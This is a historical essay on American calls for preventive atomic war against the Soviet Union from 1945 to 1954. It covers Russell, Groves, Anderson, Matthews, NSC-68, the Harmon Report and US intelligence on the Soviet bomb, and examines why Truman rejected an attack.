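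Russell's later statements confused matters further. In 1951 he admitted having once hoped that threats might bring the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war a Communist invention. Marseille published the 1948 letter in 1954, and in 1959 Russell told the BBC that the charge was "entirely true, and I don't repent of it". In his autobiography he blamed the denials on a bad memory. Perkins argues that the denials were accurate, since Russell was denying that he had called for unconditional war, and that Russell blurred the record in his later confessions to make the Marseille letter look milder than it was. The first claim is well documented, but the second is Perkins's guess about Russell's motives.

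It is also unclear when Russell gave up the idea. Perkins thinks Russell mostly had by mid-1948, but notes a relapse in *The New Leader* of 3 September 1949, where Russell wrote that the Russians might soon have the bomb and that the West should use its temporary advantage to insist on safeguards, even to the point of war. The Soviets had tested a bomb five days earlier, but Truman had not yet announced it. A writer in *The Spectator* (1996) says that Russell repeated and extended his view in 1950 and dropped it only after the Soviets had a hydrogen bomb.

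Russell's listeners in 1950 still heard a call for war. That November, according to the Russell scholar Andrew Bone, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn Russell, its own president, for recent statements "on the desirability of a preventive war", though only 50 of its 422 members were there. In *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, Bone writes that the Soviet test changed Russell's outlook on international politics but that his anti-Communism softened only after a considerable delay.

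### Destroying the bomb programme

Groves made the plainest case for a strike limited to a rival's atomic plants. In a January 1946 memorandum, published in the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, he wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not allow any power it did not fully trust to make or possess atomic weapons. If such a country began to make them, a realistic United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat.

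Groves described what a realistic country would do but did not ask the president to do it. He gave no date or target, and the task would not have seemed urgent to him, since he had recently estimated that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away. He had also helped plan for diplomacy. In November 1945, he and Bush advised the secretary of state, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, on what to do with American bombs while the powers negotiated over international control. Their tentative answer assumed that the United States would continue for the present to make at least the explosive material.

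In a 1948 magazine article, William Laurence, the science reporter of *The New York Times*, argued that Washington should press Moscow to accept international control and, if it refused, destroy the Soviet atomic plants before they could produce a bomb. His readers had reason to think he knew the subject, because the Manhattan Project had given him privileged access during the war.

Major General Orvil Anderson of the Air Force drew the idea of striking first from the theory of bombing, before the atomic bomb existed. "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit," he told an interviewer in September 1943. After the war he was the main author of a volume of the US Strategic Bombing Survey on the air campaigns against Japan. It redefined aggression so that an enemy committed an act of war by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction, and destroying that force before the enemy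 could use it counted as defence. By this definition, the Soviet bomb programme was an act of war from the day it began.

Anderson taught this doctrine as commandant of the Air War College. He lectured that most bombers would reach their targets, so the only defence was to destroy the enemy's bombers and the industry behind them first. The Air Force suspended him after he said much the same to the press in 1950. Time's *Background For War* (1950) quotes his offer to "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to.

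By the time Anderson spoke, the case for a strike had become much weaker. *Time* pointed out that he could only have meant attacking bomb factories, because nobody could be confident of destroying the bombs that the Soviets had already made and hidden. It guessed that they had more than ten bombs and fewer than sixty. A strike would have made much more sense in the summer of 1948, when the Soviet Union had no bombs and depended on a single reactor in the Urals for its plutonium. Even then, the United States would have needed to know where the reactor was and to have bombers that could reach it.

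### The Joint Chiefs and the first blow

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wrote plans for a war with the Soviet Union during these years. Some historians treat the plans as evidence of intent to wage preventive war. Perkins, relying on an earlier book about the Pentagon's secret plans, says that plans such as Broiler featured surprise nuclear attacks and that the Defense Department advocated conditional preventive war from 1946 to 1950.

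Gentile's account of the plans is more persuasive. The planners assumed that any war would be total and that the United States would begin its part in the war by dropping atomic bombs on Soviet industry. That is a plan for how to fight, which every general staff needs. From 1948 the plans also had American and British troops retreating through Europe and trying to hold the Soviets at the Rhine, which suggests that the planners had in mind a war started by the Soviet army. The early post-war studies predicted that Moscow would avoid a major conflict for several years and that a Soviet miscalculation would be the most likely cause of war.

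The better evidence is in a few papers that discuss who should strike first. In February 1947, in guidance on preparing industry for war, the Joint Chiefs worried that a surprise attack would leave the country no time to mobilise. They wrote that the United States should recognise early when a war was "practically at hand", and that "early U.S. entry will yield important military advantages". Taken literally, this is advice about preemption or joining a war in good time, since it assumes that a war is coming anyway. But a reader who thought war with the Soviet Union was certain could take it as permission to start one.

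The most important paper came from the board that evaluated Operation Crossroads, the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. Its chairman was Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In December 1947 the board concluded that atomic bombs, together with biological and chemical weapons, could depopulate vast areas of the earth. Since an enemy with such weapons could attack by surprise, the board wanted Americans to revise their traditional definition of aggression. "Offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense," it wrote, and the United States had to be ready to use them before an enemy could do significant damage.

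The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider the change. They sent him the report with the relevant paragraphs in brackets and wrote that the change was a political decision for him to make. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, added a letter explaining that the bracketed passages concerned new laws. Congress would redefine aggression and "incipient attack" and make it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic retaliation to prevent an atomic attack.

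Gentile reads the use of "retaliation" for a first strike as Forrestal hedging. The proposal would have given the president standing authority to strike once an attack was in preparation, and how early he could use it would have depended on the definition of "incipient". The surviving wording allows either a narrow definition, under which the board was asking for a right of preemption, or one as broad as Anderson's, under which it was asking for preventive war.

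Individual officers were sometimes blunter. Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who sat with the Crossroads board, had no objection to bombing Moscow with atomic weapons. In a classified memorandum to the Navy's General Board in April 1948, he strongly advocated a preventive war that relied heavily on nuclear weapons. In 1947 an article in the Air Force's professional journal, *Air University Quarterly Review*, proposed one-way bombing missions over the Soviet Union, arguing that the best defence was "the first offense in force". A year later Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wrote in the same journal that the public should be "enlightened" about the danger it faced, so that the government would have the power to act against an enemy preparing to attack.

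### The summer of 1950

The argument reached the front pages two months into the Korean War. On 25 August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the Navy, spoke at the 150th anniversary of the Boston naval shipyard to a crowd that Time estimated at 100,000. Matthews, an Omaha lawyer, had been in office for fifteen months and admitted that he knew little about naval affairs.

*What Are We Waiting For*, an online collection about the preventive war controversy of 1950 and 1951, summarises the speech. Matthews said that the American revolutionaries had become "aggressors for freedom" by starting a war with Britain, and that Americans should now become "aggressors for peace". He wanted them to prepare to resist any attack and then declare themselves willing to pay any price for peace, even that of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

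Matthews named no target, deadline or terms, although "compel cooperation" comes close to Russell's ultimatum. He held a higher office than any other American who publicly said in these years that he would accept a war of aggression as policy. The government disowned the speech within two days. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war on 1 September, and Anderson lost his command at the same time.

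The controversy brought Matthews a large amount of mail, which is now in the Truman Library's *Matthews, Francis P. Papers*. One supporter, Edwin Hopkins of New York, enclosed the lyrics of a marching song called "What Are We Waiting For". Many who wrote in favour thought the atomic bomb would win a war outright, and knew little about its effects or how few bombs the United States had. The letters show that the idea had enthusiasts, but they do not reliably measure public opinion, because people with strong views are the most likely to write.

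John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the implosion bomb, was more emphatic in private. He is supposed to have said in 1950 that if others proposed to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. The remark became famous through an obituary in *Life* in 1957, so he could not confirm or correct it. As reported, it includes no conditions and does not distinguish a strike on atomic plants from a general war.

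*Time* rejected the advocates' case, saying that preventive war in 1950 would be "a blunder of tragic proportions". It conceded that the American advantage would never again be as great and that most military men now expected the Russians to have a couple of hundred bombs soon. But it argued that the Red Army would take Western Europe while the two sides exchanged atomic blows. Soviet leaders could then abandon their ruined cities and rule from the industrial centres of the West. Washington would have to bomb those centres, invade against atomic weapons, or leave Europe in Soviet hands.

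### The case for war, premise by premise

None of the advocates set out the whole argument in order, but it is possible to assemble it from what they said. A government that can fight now or wait does better to fight now only if the cost of war now is less than the cost of war later multiplied by the chance that waiting leads to war:

C(now) < p × C(later)

As a hypothetical example, if a later war would do five times as much harm as a war now, fighting now makes sense once the chance of the later war exceeds 20%. If the later war would do only a quarter more harm, the chance must exceed 80%. Advocates of attacking therefore had to show that a later war was very likely and would be far worse, and that a war now would do fairly little harm.

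The arguments for attacking began with the claim that the American advantage would shrink. In early 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, after consulting Groves's command, advised the officials preparing for a United Nations atomic commission that American pre-eminence would decline. The claim rests partly on a forecast of Soviet progress, which proved correct. It also depends on a larger stockpile no longer being an advantage past a certain point, since the United States could expect to continue to have more bombs. *Time* had made this point in August 1945, writing that 500 bombs would be as decisive as 50,000.

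The next claim was that a hostile Soviet Union would use its bombs or threaten to. Russell based this on an analogy with Hitler. He had supported appeasement in the 1930s, later regretted it, and expected Stalin to respond to concessions as Hitler had. The diplomat George Kennan thought Stalin would be much less adventurist than Hitler, and the study for the Office of Net Assessment gives his judgement as part of the reason preventive war never got a serious hearing. The military's own early studies were closer to Kennan's view, since they expected the Soviets to avoid a major war for several years. Anderson did not need the analogy, because his doctrine treated building the force as an offence in itself.

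The advocates then had to rule out any peaceful way of living with a Soviet bomb. They had good evidence that Moscow would not accept inspection, but much less for their assumption that only an enforceable agreement would be safe. If the threat of retaliation can keep both sides from attacking, p may be small even without an agreement, and most of the case for war fails. Gentile argues that American planners before 1950 thought about winning a war and gave little thought to deterring one, which helps explain why leaving out deterrence troubled them so little. Russell had less excuse, because his *Cavalcade* article of October 1945 described a fallback in which the United States kept its bombs and protected any country that joined it in an alliance. Yet at Westminster School he listed only three alternatives, an early war, a late war or submission.

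Finally, the case for war assumed that the United States could win easily, and the Pentagon's own research cast doubt on that. In May 1949 a committee of officers delivered the Harmon Report on a planned atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities. They estimated that it would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without greatly weakening the Soviet will to fight, and that it might unite the population behind its government. The offensive's main benefit was that it would do this damage quickly. Earlier in the period when only the United States had atomic bombs, it had too few to do even this much.

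The victors would also have had to stop a defeated Soviet Union from starting another atomic programme, by occupying it, inspecting it for decades, or bombing it again. Russell saw this and proposed a Western alliance that would impose itself on the world until the world had been "educated into a unified sanity". The airmen mostly did not look beyond destroying Soviet industry.

The argument for attacking was strongest for someone who, in about 1948, believed that a later war was nearly certain and that the Red Army would not get far into Western Europe. Few people with access to the war plans could have believed the second claim.

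### When the advocates spoke

| Date | Advocate | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | Russell | Ultimatum, in the belief that Moscow will probably agree |
| January 1946 | Groves | Strike on the programme of any untrusted state |
| December 1947 | Crossroads board | Readiness to strike first under a new definition of aggression |
| April 1948 | Ofstie, in a classified memorandum | General war with atomic weapons |
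| May 1948 | Russell, in a private letter | Ultimatum, in the belief that it will lead to war |
| 1948 | Laurence | Ultimatum, then a strike on atomic plants |
| **29 August 1949** | | **Soviet test** |
| 3 September 1949 | Russell, unaware of the test | Insistence on safeguards, to the point of war |
| 1950 | Von Neumann, as reported in 1957 | Immediate bombing |
| August 1950 | Matthews | War to compel cooperation for peace |
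| August 1950 | Anderson | Strike on the "A-bomb nests" |

Military officers raised the idea of striking first in classified papers, mostly in 1947 and 1948, while the United States alone had the bomb. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1959 that preventive war had been a "live issue" before 1950 among "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans. Public argument was loudest in August and September 1950, a year after the American monopoly ended, when the Soviet bomb and the Korean War had made the danger easier to imagine. By then, a preventive war would have been more dangerous than in 1948.

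Any list of calls for preventive war over-represents public speeches, because newspapers printed them. Russell's views are especially well documented, since he has an archive, a journal and several biographers devoted to him. Private opinions left fewer records, and officers worded theirs cryptically, which Gentile attributes to the American ideal of never throwing the first punch. An officer who wrote of "offensive measures" or early entry into a war could deny that he had proposed to start one, so a count of explicit calls for preventive war probably misses some people who favoured it.

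Some later writers have also wrongly listed people as supporters of a first strike, including the physicist Leo Szilard. One passage offered as evidence dates from the Second World War and argues for rigid control of uranium deposits, "if necessary by force", which could mean many things short of an atomic attack on the Soviet Union. Public statements can also understate a person's support for war. Russell's letter to Marseille was more warlike than anything he published, and his readers learned of it only because Marseille asked to print it six years later.

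## Why the Truman administration refused, and what it knew

The advocates of attacking the Soviet Union mostly assumed the United States would win. The Truman administration's fullest written answer to them dates from April 1950, after the atomic monopoly had ended. For the years before that, the best evidence is what the United States could have done if it had attacked.

### Bombs and bombers

Any attack would have depended on atomic bombs, and the United States had very few. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official count. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals, gives higher numbers.

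| Year | Bombs, official count | Total explosive power, megatons | Bombs at year-end, NRDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The two counts probably differ because they refer to different months. The official sheet gives no month, but *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) puts the June 1948 stockpile at barely 50, the official figure for that year. If the official counts date from the middle of each year, the two series form one rising sequence from 1946 onwards: 9, 11, 13, 32, 50, 110 and so on. Some histories give 56 for 1948, perhaps because they add the 43 bombs the United States built to the 13 it already had without subtracting the six it retired.

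The Strategic Air Command, which the Army Air Forces set up in March 1946 to deliver the bombs, was in poor shape. According to Battle, whose essay draws largely on other historians' books, in 1947 it had half its intended manpower and twenty-two B-29 bombers able to carry an atomic weapon. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the bombs and told so few officers about them that the planners who wrote the war plan Broiler in 1947 assumed a stock of at least a hundred. Broiler called for dropping thirty-four bombs on twenty-four cities, including seven on Moscow. The country had fewer than thirty-four. Some of the targets also lay beyond the B-29's range, and Air Force leaders quietly accepted that the crews who bombed them could not fly home.

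Crews would also have struggled to find their targets. By 1947 the Air Force had listed about 4,000 industrial targets in the Soviet Union, but its folders on them were out of date and often wrong. The United States had no agents inside the country before 1949. Much of what it knew came from interviews with former soldiers in Germany, Austria and Japan who had fought the Soviets. In October 1948 Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, said he doubted that unescorted bombers could get through Soviet defences and hit "targets whose locations are not accurately known". Denfeld was competing with the Air Force for money, but the Air Force had already conceded the point about targets by calling its own 1946 plan provisional until better intelligence arrived.

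The shortage of bombs was a much stronger argument against general war than against a strike on the Soviet atomic plants, an option Groves and Laurence had discussed. Thirteen bombs would have been plenty for one reactor and a few laboratories. But the Air Force could not reliably locate oil refineries, and it would have had to find a secret site in the southern Urals. Even a successful strike would have left the Soviet army in the middle of Germany.

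### What an atomic offensive would achieve

By Battle's figures, in 1948 the Soviet Union had 175 divisions of its own and another 75 from Eastern Europe, against fewer than 20 American and European ones. Scholars such as Matthew Evangelista doubt that the Soviet army had enough offensive power to dominate Europe. In response, Ojserkis's doctoral thesis, *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, argues that Soviet superiority in conventional forces was real, though the administration may have overstated it. Officials in Washington believed that the Soviets could overrun much of Western Europe, and this belief influenced American decisions more than the Soviets' true strength did.

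In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet war effort. A committee with two officers from each service answered in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), known as the Harmon Report. The report examined the current war plan, Trojan, which allowed about thirty days for the attack on the seventy cities. The committee expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and 4 million other casualties among the cities' 28 million inhabitants. It also thought the Soviets could partly repair the damage to their industry.

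The offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, or critically weaken its leaders' hold on the people. The Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East "would not be seriously impaired", which was the most discouraging finding for anyone who wanted to attack first. The army would weaken later, as fuel ran short and no new aircraft arrived, but the committee could not say when, because that depended on stockpiles about which it had little reliable information. According to an intelligence estimate the committee used, the Soviets might take Western Europe, Scandinavia, most of Italy and much of the Middle East within about ninety days.

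For these results, Harmon and colleagues had instructions to assume that every planned bomb would reach its target, because another study was examining whether the bombers would get through. An offensive in earlier years would have done less damage, since the United States had about three times as many bombs in 1949 as in 1948, and thirteen times as many as in 1947.

The committee still favored atomic bombing. It called the advantages of using the bombs early in a war "transcending" and wanted as many as possible ready for delivery. Trojan also assumed that Soviet aggression had started the war. An American surprise attack might have done better by catching Soviet forces unprepared and destroying some bombers on the ground. But the Soviet divisions would still have been in Germany, and the West would still have had no army able to stop them. So years before it had a bomb, the Soviet Union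 could threaten to answer an American attack by overrunning Western Europe.

Truman did little to change this balance. In May 1948 he set a ceiling of $15 billion for the next military budget. The services asked for $29 billion, and then calculated that they needed $23.6 billion just to keep the forces they had. In January 1949 Truman asked Congress for $14.24 billion. He was far from starting a war himself. Battle writes that he feared the appearance of rearmament would provoke the Soviets into one.

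### The case against war in NSC-68

On 31 January 1950, four months after he announced the Soviet test, Truman ordered a review of American aims in peace and war in light of the Soviet bomb. Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, led the team that wrote the review between February and April. The resulting National Security Council paper, *NSC 68*, considered continuing current policies, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, and going to war, but recommended building up strength quickly instead.

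Nitze's team first set out the case for war. Its supporters argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and held back its armies only because that suited it. Some added that democracies probably could not mobilise their resources except in the crisis of a war. The team called this "a powerful argument in the light of history" and wrote that the free world would have to prove it wrong.

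The team began its reply with the military position. It granted that the United States could strike a powerful blow, but estimated that atomic attacks alone would not make the Kremlin capitulate and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia. A long war would follow, in which the free institutions of Western Europe would perish. The Harmon committee had reached much the same conclusion about Soviet capitulation and the Soviet advance eleven months earlier.

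The team gave at least as much weight to political and moral reasons. It expected many Americans to find a surprise attack repugnant. The public would probably support the war once it began, but the shock of being responsible for the attack would be "morally corrosive". Many people would doubt that the war was just or that the government had honestly tried every peaceful alternative. Even more would doubt it in Western Europe, particularly after a Soviet occupation, because the occupiers would have killed the people best able to argue otherwise. After such a war, it would be hard to build a decent international order, and military victory would have brought the United States hardly any closer to winning the ideological conflict.

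Nearly all of this concerns how Americans and Europeans would react afterwards. NSC-68 treated the political and moral costs as sufficient to "rule out an attack" unless it was clearly a counter-blow to one already on its way, though it did not argue that an unprovoked attack would be wrong whatever its results. If a Soviet attack was on its way, the United States should strike with its full weight, if possible before the Soviet blow landed. NSC-68 therefore rejected preventive war but accepted preemption, which left open the question the Crossroads board had raised in 1947 about how early an attack counts as under way.

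In the paper, Nitze's team also rejected the kind of ultimatum Russell had proposed, writing that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force agreements on Moscow. American officials had occasionally hinted at such threats in conversation. Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister in September 1945 that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviets did not stop stalling. By 1950 the government had ruled out seriously threatening to use the bomb, at least to force agreements.

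A preventive war to keep the Soviets from having the bomb would also have needed larger aims than Nitze's team was willing to adopt. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, the team did not want unconditional surrender or the subjugation of the Russian people even if the Soviets started a war. Such limited aims suit a war to repel an attack, but they would not have stopped a defeated Soviet Union from building another reactor.

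NSC-68 may not show what officials privately believed, because Nitze wrote it to win support for higher military spending and hoped that Truman would publish it. He said in 1953 that only about one per cent of it was really secret, and that he had left out his target of about $50 billion a year because other departments would not have agreed to the paper with that figure in it. It therefore had to make rearmament look like the only sensible choice, and a warlike passage would have embarrassed the president if he published it. Still, Nitze's private papers are consistent with it. In January 1950 he advised Secretary of State Dean Acheson to begin the study with a presumption in favour of using atomic weapons only in retaliation for an enemy's use of them.

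### Truman's public rejection

Truman gave his own answer a week after Matthews's speech in Boston, in a broadcast from the White House on the evening of 1 September 1950. He spoke mainly to explain why American soldiers were fighting in Korea. The seventh of eight policy points in the Truman Library's text is that the United States does not believe in aggressive or preventive war. "Such war is the weapon of dictators," he said, "not of free democratic countries like the United States." He also said that he did not want the fighting in Korea to grow into a general war, and announced plans to raise the armed forces from about one and a half million people to nearly three million.

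General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, relieved Anderson of his command. Gentile writes that Anderson had openly challenged the official policy of containing the Soviet Union and terrified the public. Matthews, by contrast, remained secretary of the Navy until the following summer, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland.

Anderson's removal is weaker evidence of moral objection than it looks. Ofstie, who had argued for preventive war in a classified memorandum, later became a vice admiral, and the Joint Chiefs kept their posts after forwarding the Crossroads proposal. Anderson was removed for speaking to the press two months into a limited war, when Moscow, Beijing and the European allies might have thought he spoke for the government. Any administration would have had to disown him, whatever it thought of the idea. The removal did not end the argument either. Brodie wrote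 to Anderson soon afterwards that the incident had presented Anderson's view to the nation more forcefully than he could have done otherwise.

Truman later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the years before 1950. That warning is fair for his planners, but it doesn't show that Truman himself was ever tempted by preventive war, and his budgets suggest that he wasn't.

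### What Washington knew about the Soviet bomb

The case for attacking also depended on when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and until September 1949 almost everyone in the American government expected that to happen later than it did. The theft of atomic secrets helps explain why the Soviets were early, but officials knew little about that either.

| Date | Soviet progress | The theft |
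|---|---|---|
| 1944 | Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of the American programme, warn that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. | Project officials believe they have stopped any substantial leak. |
| Spring 1945 | Groves expects a Soviet bomb in about twenty years. | |
| September 1945 | | Igor Gouzenko defects in Ottawa with proof of atomic spying in Canada. |
| December 1946 | | American codebreakers read a Soviet cable that lists scientists working on the bomb. |
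| July 1948 | The CIA gives mid-1953 as the most probable date. | |
| July 1949 | An interagency estimate gives the same date. | |
| September 1949 | Aircraft detect the Soviet test, and Truman announces it. | Decrypted cables lead the FBI to suspect Fuchs. |
| January–February 1950 | | Fuchs confesses, and British police arrest him. |

Scientists generally made better forecasts than soldiers and intelligence officers. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that a determined country could repeat the American work in five or six years. They knew that much of the difficulty lay in engineering that any industrial state could eventually master. Groves thought the Soviet Union was too backward to do it that quickly, and he had more influence on the official view.

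The official estimates fell between the two but were still far too long. In July 1948 the director of the CIA, Rear Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman that a Soviet test by mid-1950 was "remotely possible" and that mid-1953 was the most probable date. Declassified documents collected by the historian Burr (2009) show that this view changed little over the following year. In July 1949 the agencies still considered mid-1953 the most likely date, and added that if the Soviets were using only one method to make their fissile material, the earliest possible date was mid-1951. On 20 September 1949, when American scientists already had radioactive debris from the bomb, CIA analysts repeated the 1953 estimate in a new paper.

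The office that wrote the estimates was partly at fault. According to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), it was cut off from nearly the whole defence and foreign policy establishment, and repeated investigations condemned its work. Its analysts overlooked evidence from the CIA's own secret sources about factories in the Soviet zone of Germany that were producing distilled calcium, which the Soviets needed to make uranium metal.

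Historians disagree about the deeper cause. Vince Houghton argues in *The Nuclear Spies* that American intelligence succeeded against the German bomb programme because Groves ran the intelligence work centrally, and failed against the Soviet one because the government broke up his organisation. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues find this unconvincing in *Book Review Roundtable*. They make the strong objection that the Americans became sure about the German programme only when they invaded and could question the scientists, which was impossible in the Soviet Union. Two of the reviewers also blame the exclusion of scientists from intelligence work after the war. One of them, Nancy Gallagher, suggests that officials like Groves kept the long forecast alive because it supported their argument for competing with the Soviets instead of cooperating.

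The United States nearly lacked the means to detect the Soviet test. In September 1947 General Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, assigned the Air Force to detect foreign nuclear explosions. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted such a system to prevent an "atomic Pearl Harbor". An interim network did not operate routinely until the spring of 1949. If the Soviets had met Kurchatov's first target and tested a bomb in 1947, the Americans might well have missed it and continued to believe that a Soviet bomb was years away.

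A weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up the first radioactive traces on 3 September 1949. They set off the system's 112th alert, after 111 caused by natural events such as earthquakes. Foreign Policy reports that Hillenkoetter first told Truman on 9 September of abnormal radioactive contamination over the North Pacific. More flights followed, and the British sent up their own aircraft after an American warning. The Navy found fission products in rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington. By 22 September the scientists agreed that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb in late August, and Truman announced it the next day. Stalin had kept the test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their own programme.

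American officials underestimated Soviet progress for years, then overestimated the Soviet arsenal. An Air Force paper of October 1949 held that Soviet bombers could already attack the north-western United States and return home. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs even at the end of 1951, and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. Washington therefore believed the window for preventive war would stay open until 1953 while it was already closing, then treated it as shut when the Soviets had almost nothing to retaliate with except their army.

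### What Washington knew about the theft

During the war, the Army's security officers thought they had espionage under control. Their agents posed as electricians, exterminators, gamblers and hotel clerks to watch suspects. According to the project's internal history of 1944, they had detected attempts at espionage, but officials believed that quick action had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, published the passage after the Department of Energy released a page that it had overlooked. Fuchs and Hall were both in touch with Soviet intelligence by the end of 1944.

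The first hard evidence of Soviet atomic espionage came from Canada. On 5 September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, left with documents that exposed a GRU network. The documents led to Alan Nunn May, whom British police arrested in March 1946. The Canadian prime minister told Truman within weeks of the defection, so the president knew from the first months of the American monopoly that the Soviets had spied on the bomb project. But Nunn May had worked on reactors, and nothing in the case showed that Moscow had the design of the plutonium bomb. The affair strengthened support in Congress for the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped the sharing of atomic information even with Britain, but it did not lead the CIA to expect a Soviet bomb any earlier than 1953.

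The better evidence came from Venona, the American project to decrypt wartime Soviet intelligence cables. At the end of 1946 its codebreakers read a 1944 message naming leading scientists on the Manhattan Project. For a long time they could read only fragments and could not match most cover names to people. In 1949 they recovered enough of one message to identify Fuchs's report on gaseous diffusion. The Army and the FBI shared these results with very few people. The CIA did not learn of the project until the early 1950s, and historians doubt that anyone told Truman about it in detail.

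A closed hearing of Congress's atomic energy committee on 17 October 1949 shows the effect of this secrecy. Hillenkoetter, the head of the CIA, insisted that the agency's estimate had been off by only a few months, which was hard to defend after the chairman read the mid-1953 forecast aloud. Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado then asked how the Soviets could have "stumble[d] on to the very best way to do this job" without help. Hillenkoetter credited the high quality of Soviet science. The FBI had by then been investigating Fuchs for several weeks, but Hillenkoetter either did not know this or chose not to tell the committee.

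Fuchs confessed to a British interrogator in late January 1950, and his arrest on 2 February made the theft public. His statement led the FBI to Harry Gold in May, and Gold led it to Greenglass in June. In those five months, Washington learned most of what it knew at the time about the Los Alamos spies.

Knowledge of the theft therefore cannot have driven American decisions about war before 1950. The only confirmed case was Nunn May's, and the estimates a president would have used to judge the urgency of an attack did not visibly account for the theft. The theft did affect decisions made in late 1949 and January 1950, because it had hastened the Soviet test. On 31 January 1950, Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb and ordered the review that became NSC-68, both in response to a Soviet bomb that might otherwise have arrived a year or more later. Nitze's team based its argument against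 preventive war on the strength of Soviet forces and on public opinion, and did not mention the spies.

News of the theft also did little to change Truman's policy in the months after Fuchs's arrest. Ojserkis points out that in May 1950 Truman proposed the lowest military budget of the post-war period, and asked his secretary of defense whether he could cut another half a billion dollars. By then he had known about the Soviet bomb for eight months and about Fuchs for three. The build-up that Nitze wanted began only after North Korea invaded the South in June. Since the Soviet bomb and the discovery of the spies did not persuade Truman to spend more on defence, they are unlikely to have brought him closer to war.

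### How historians explain the refusal

Historians agree that no president adopted preventive war, but they disagree about how near the government came to it and what held it back. Marc Trachtenberg, writing in the late 1980s, attributed the most influence to the idea. He argued that American leaders expected to lose their nuclear advantage soon, and that anxiety about this shaped their policy until about 1954. This anxiety could make even leaders who did not favour an attack cautious while they felt weak, and more willing to take risks once rearmament had given them the upper hand.

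NSC-68 supports Trachtenberg in several places. Nitze's team wrote that American atomic superiority was holding the Soviets back for the time being, and that unless the West used the opportunity to rearm, a "disastrous situation" might arise in 1954. "Time is short," they added. They saw the American advantage as temporary, though this reasoning led to larger armies instead of an attack. The Joint Chiefs' papers of 1947 also support Trachtenberg. Truman's budgets do not, because until June 1950 he budgeted as if he had plenty of time.

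In a 1990 survey covering 1945 to 1955, Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel found serious discussion of preventive war among people with influence. The Crossroads board's report and Ofstie's memorandum are examples of such discussion. They show that senior officers could propose preventive war without disgrace, but not that the people who would have made the decision considered it. Truman and his secretaries of state left no comparable papers weighing a date or a list of targets.

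In a book published in 2000, George Quester asked instead why a country with a nuclear monopoly did so little to keep it. The stockpile figures and the Harmon Report suggest a practical answer: the United States could not have won without greater sacrifices than it was willing to make. But the practical obstacles were partly the result of choices. The Truman administration disbanded most of the army, left the bombers short of men, and kept the military budget at about half of what the services requested. If it had seriously intended to enforce the monopoly, it could have bought a stronger force by 1948, as the United States did within three years of the Korean invasion.

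In a 2007 study, Scott Silverstone gave the most weight to moral and democratic norms. He argued that Americans believed a democracy does not start preventive wars, and that this belief restrained leaders who might otherwise have found the strategic case attractive. Truman's broadcast supports this reading, but NSC-68 is stronger evidence, because Nitze's team had already given a sufficient military reason to reject war and still wrote that moral and political reasons ruled it out. The cryptic wording of the officers who wanted to strike first also suggests that they expected disapproval. However, this evidence is weakened by the fact that officials have every reason to say they are acting on principle when they refuse to do something they could not easily do anyway.

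The documents from before the Soviet test support the practical explanation, mainly because they offer so few others. Those from 1950 support a mixed explanation, in which the Soviet army in Europe and the likely reaction of allies and voters were each enough to rule out an attack. Nobody in the government had to decide which reason would have been decisive alone.

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, reopened the question that September. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the arms race became unbearable, the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a real threat. Eisenhower rejected the idea, and his administration's policy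 paper at the end of that year formally ruled out preventive war. The United States had 1,703 nuclear weapons by then, so a shortage of bombs no longer made an attack impractical, as it had in 1947. But the Soviets had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953 and could probably have destroyed some American or European cities in return, so we cannot tell from Eisenhower's refusal whether he would have attacked a Soviet Union unable to retaliate.

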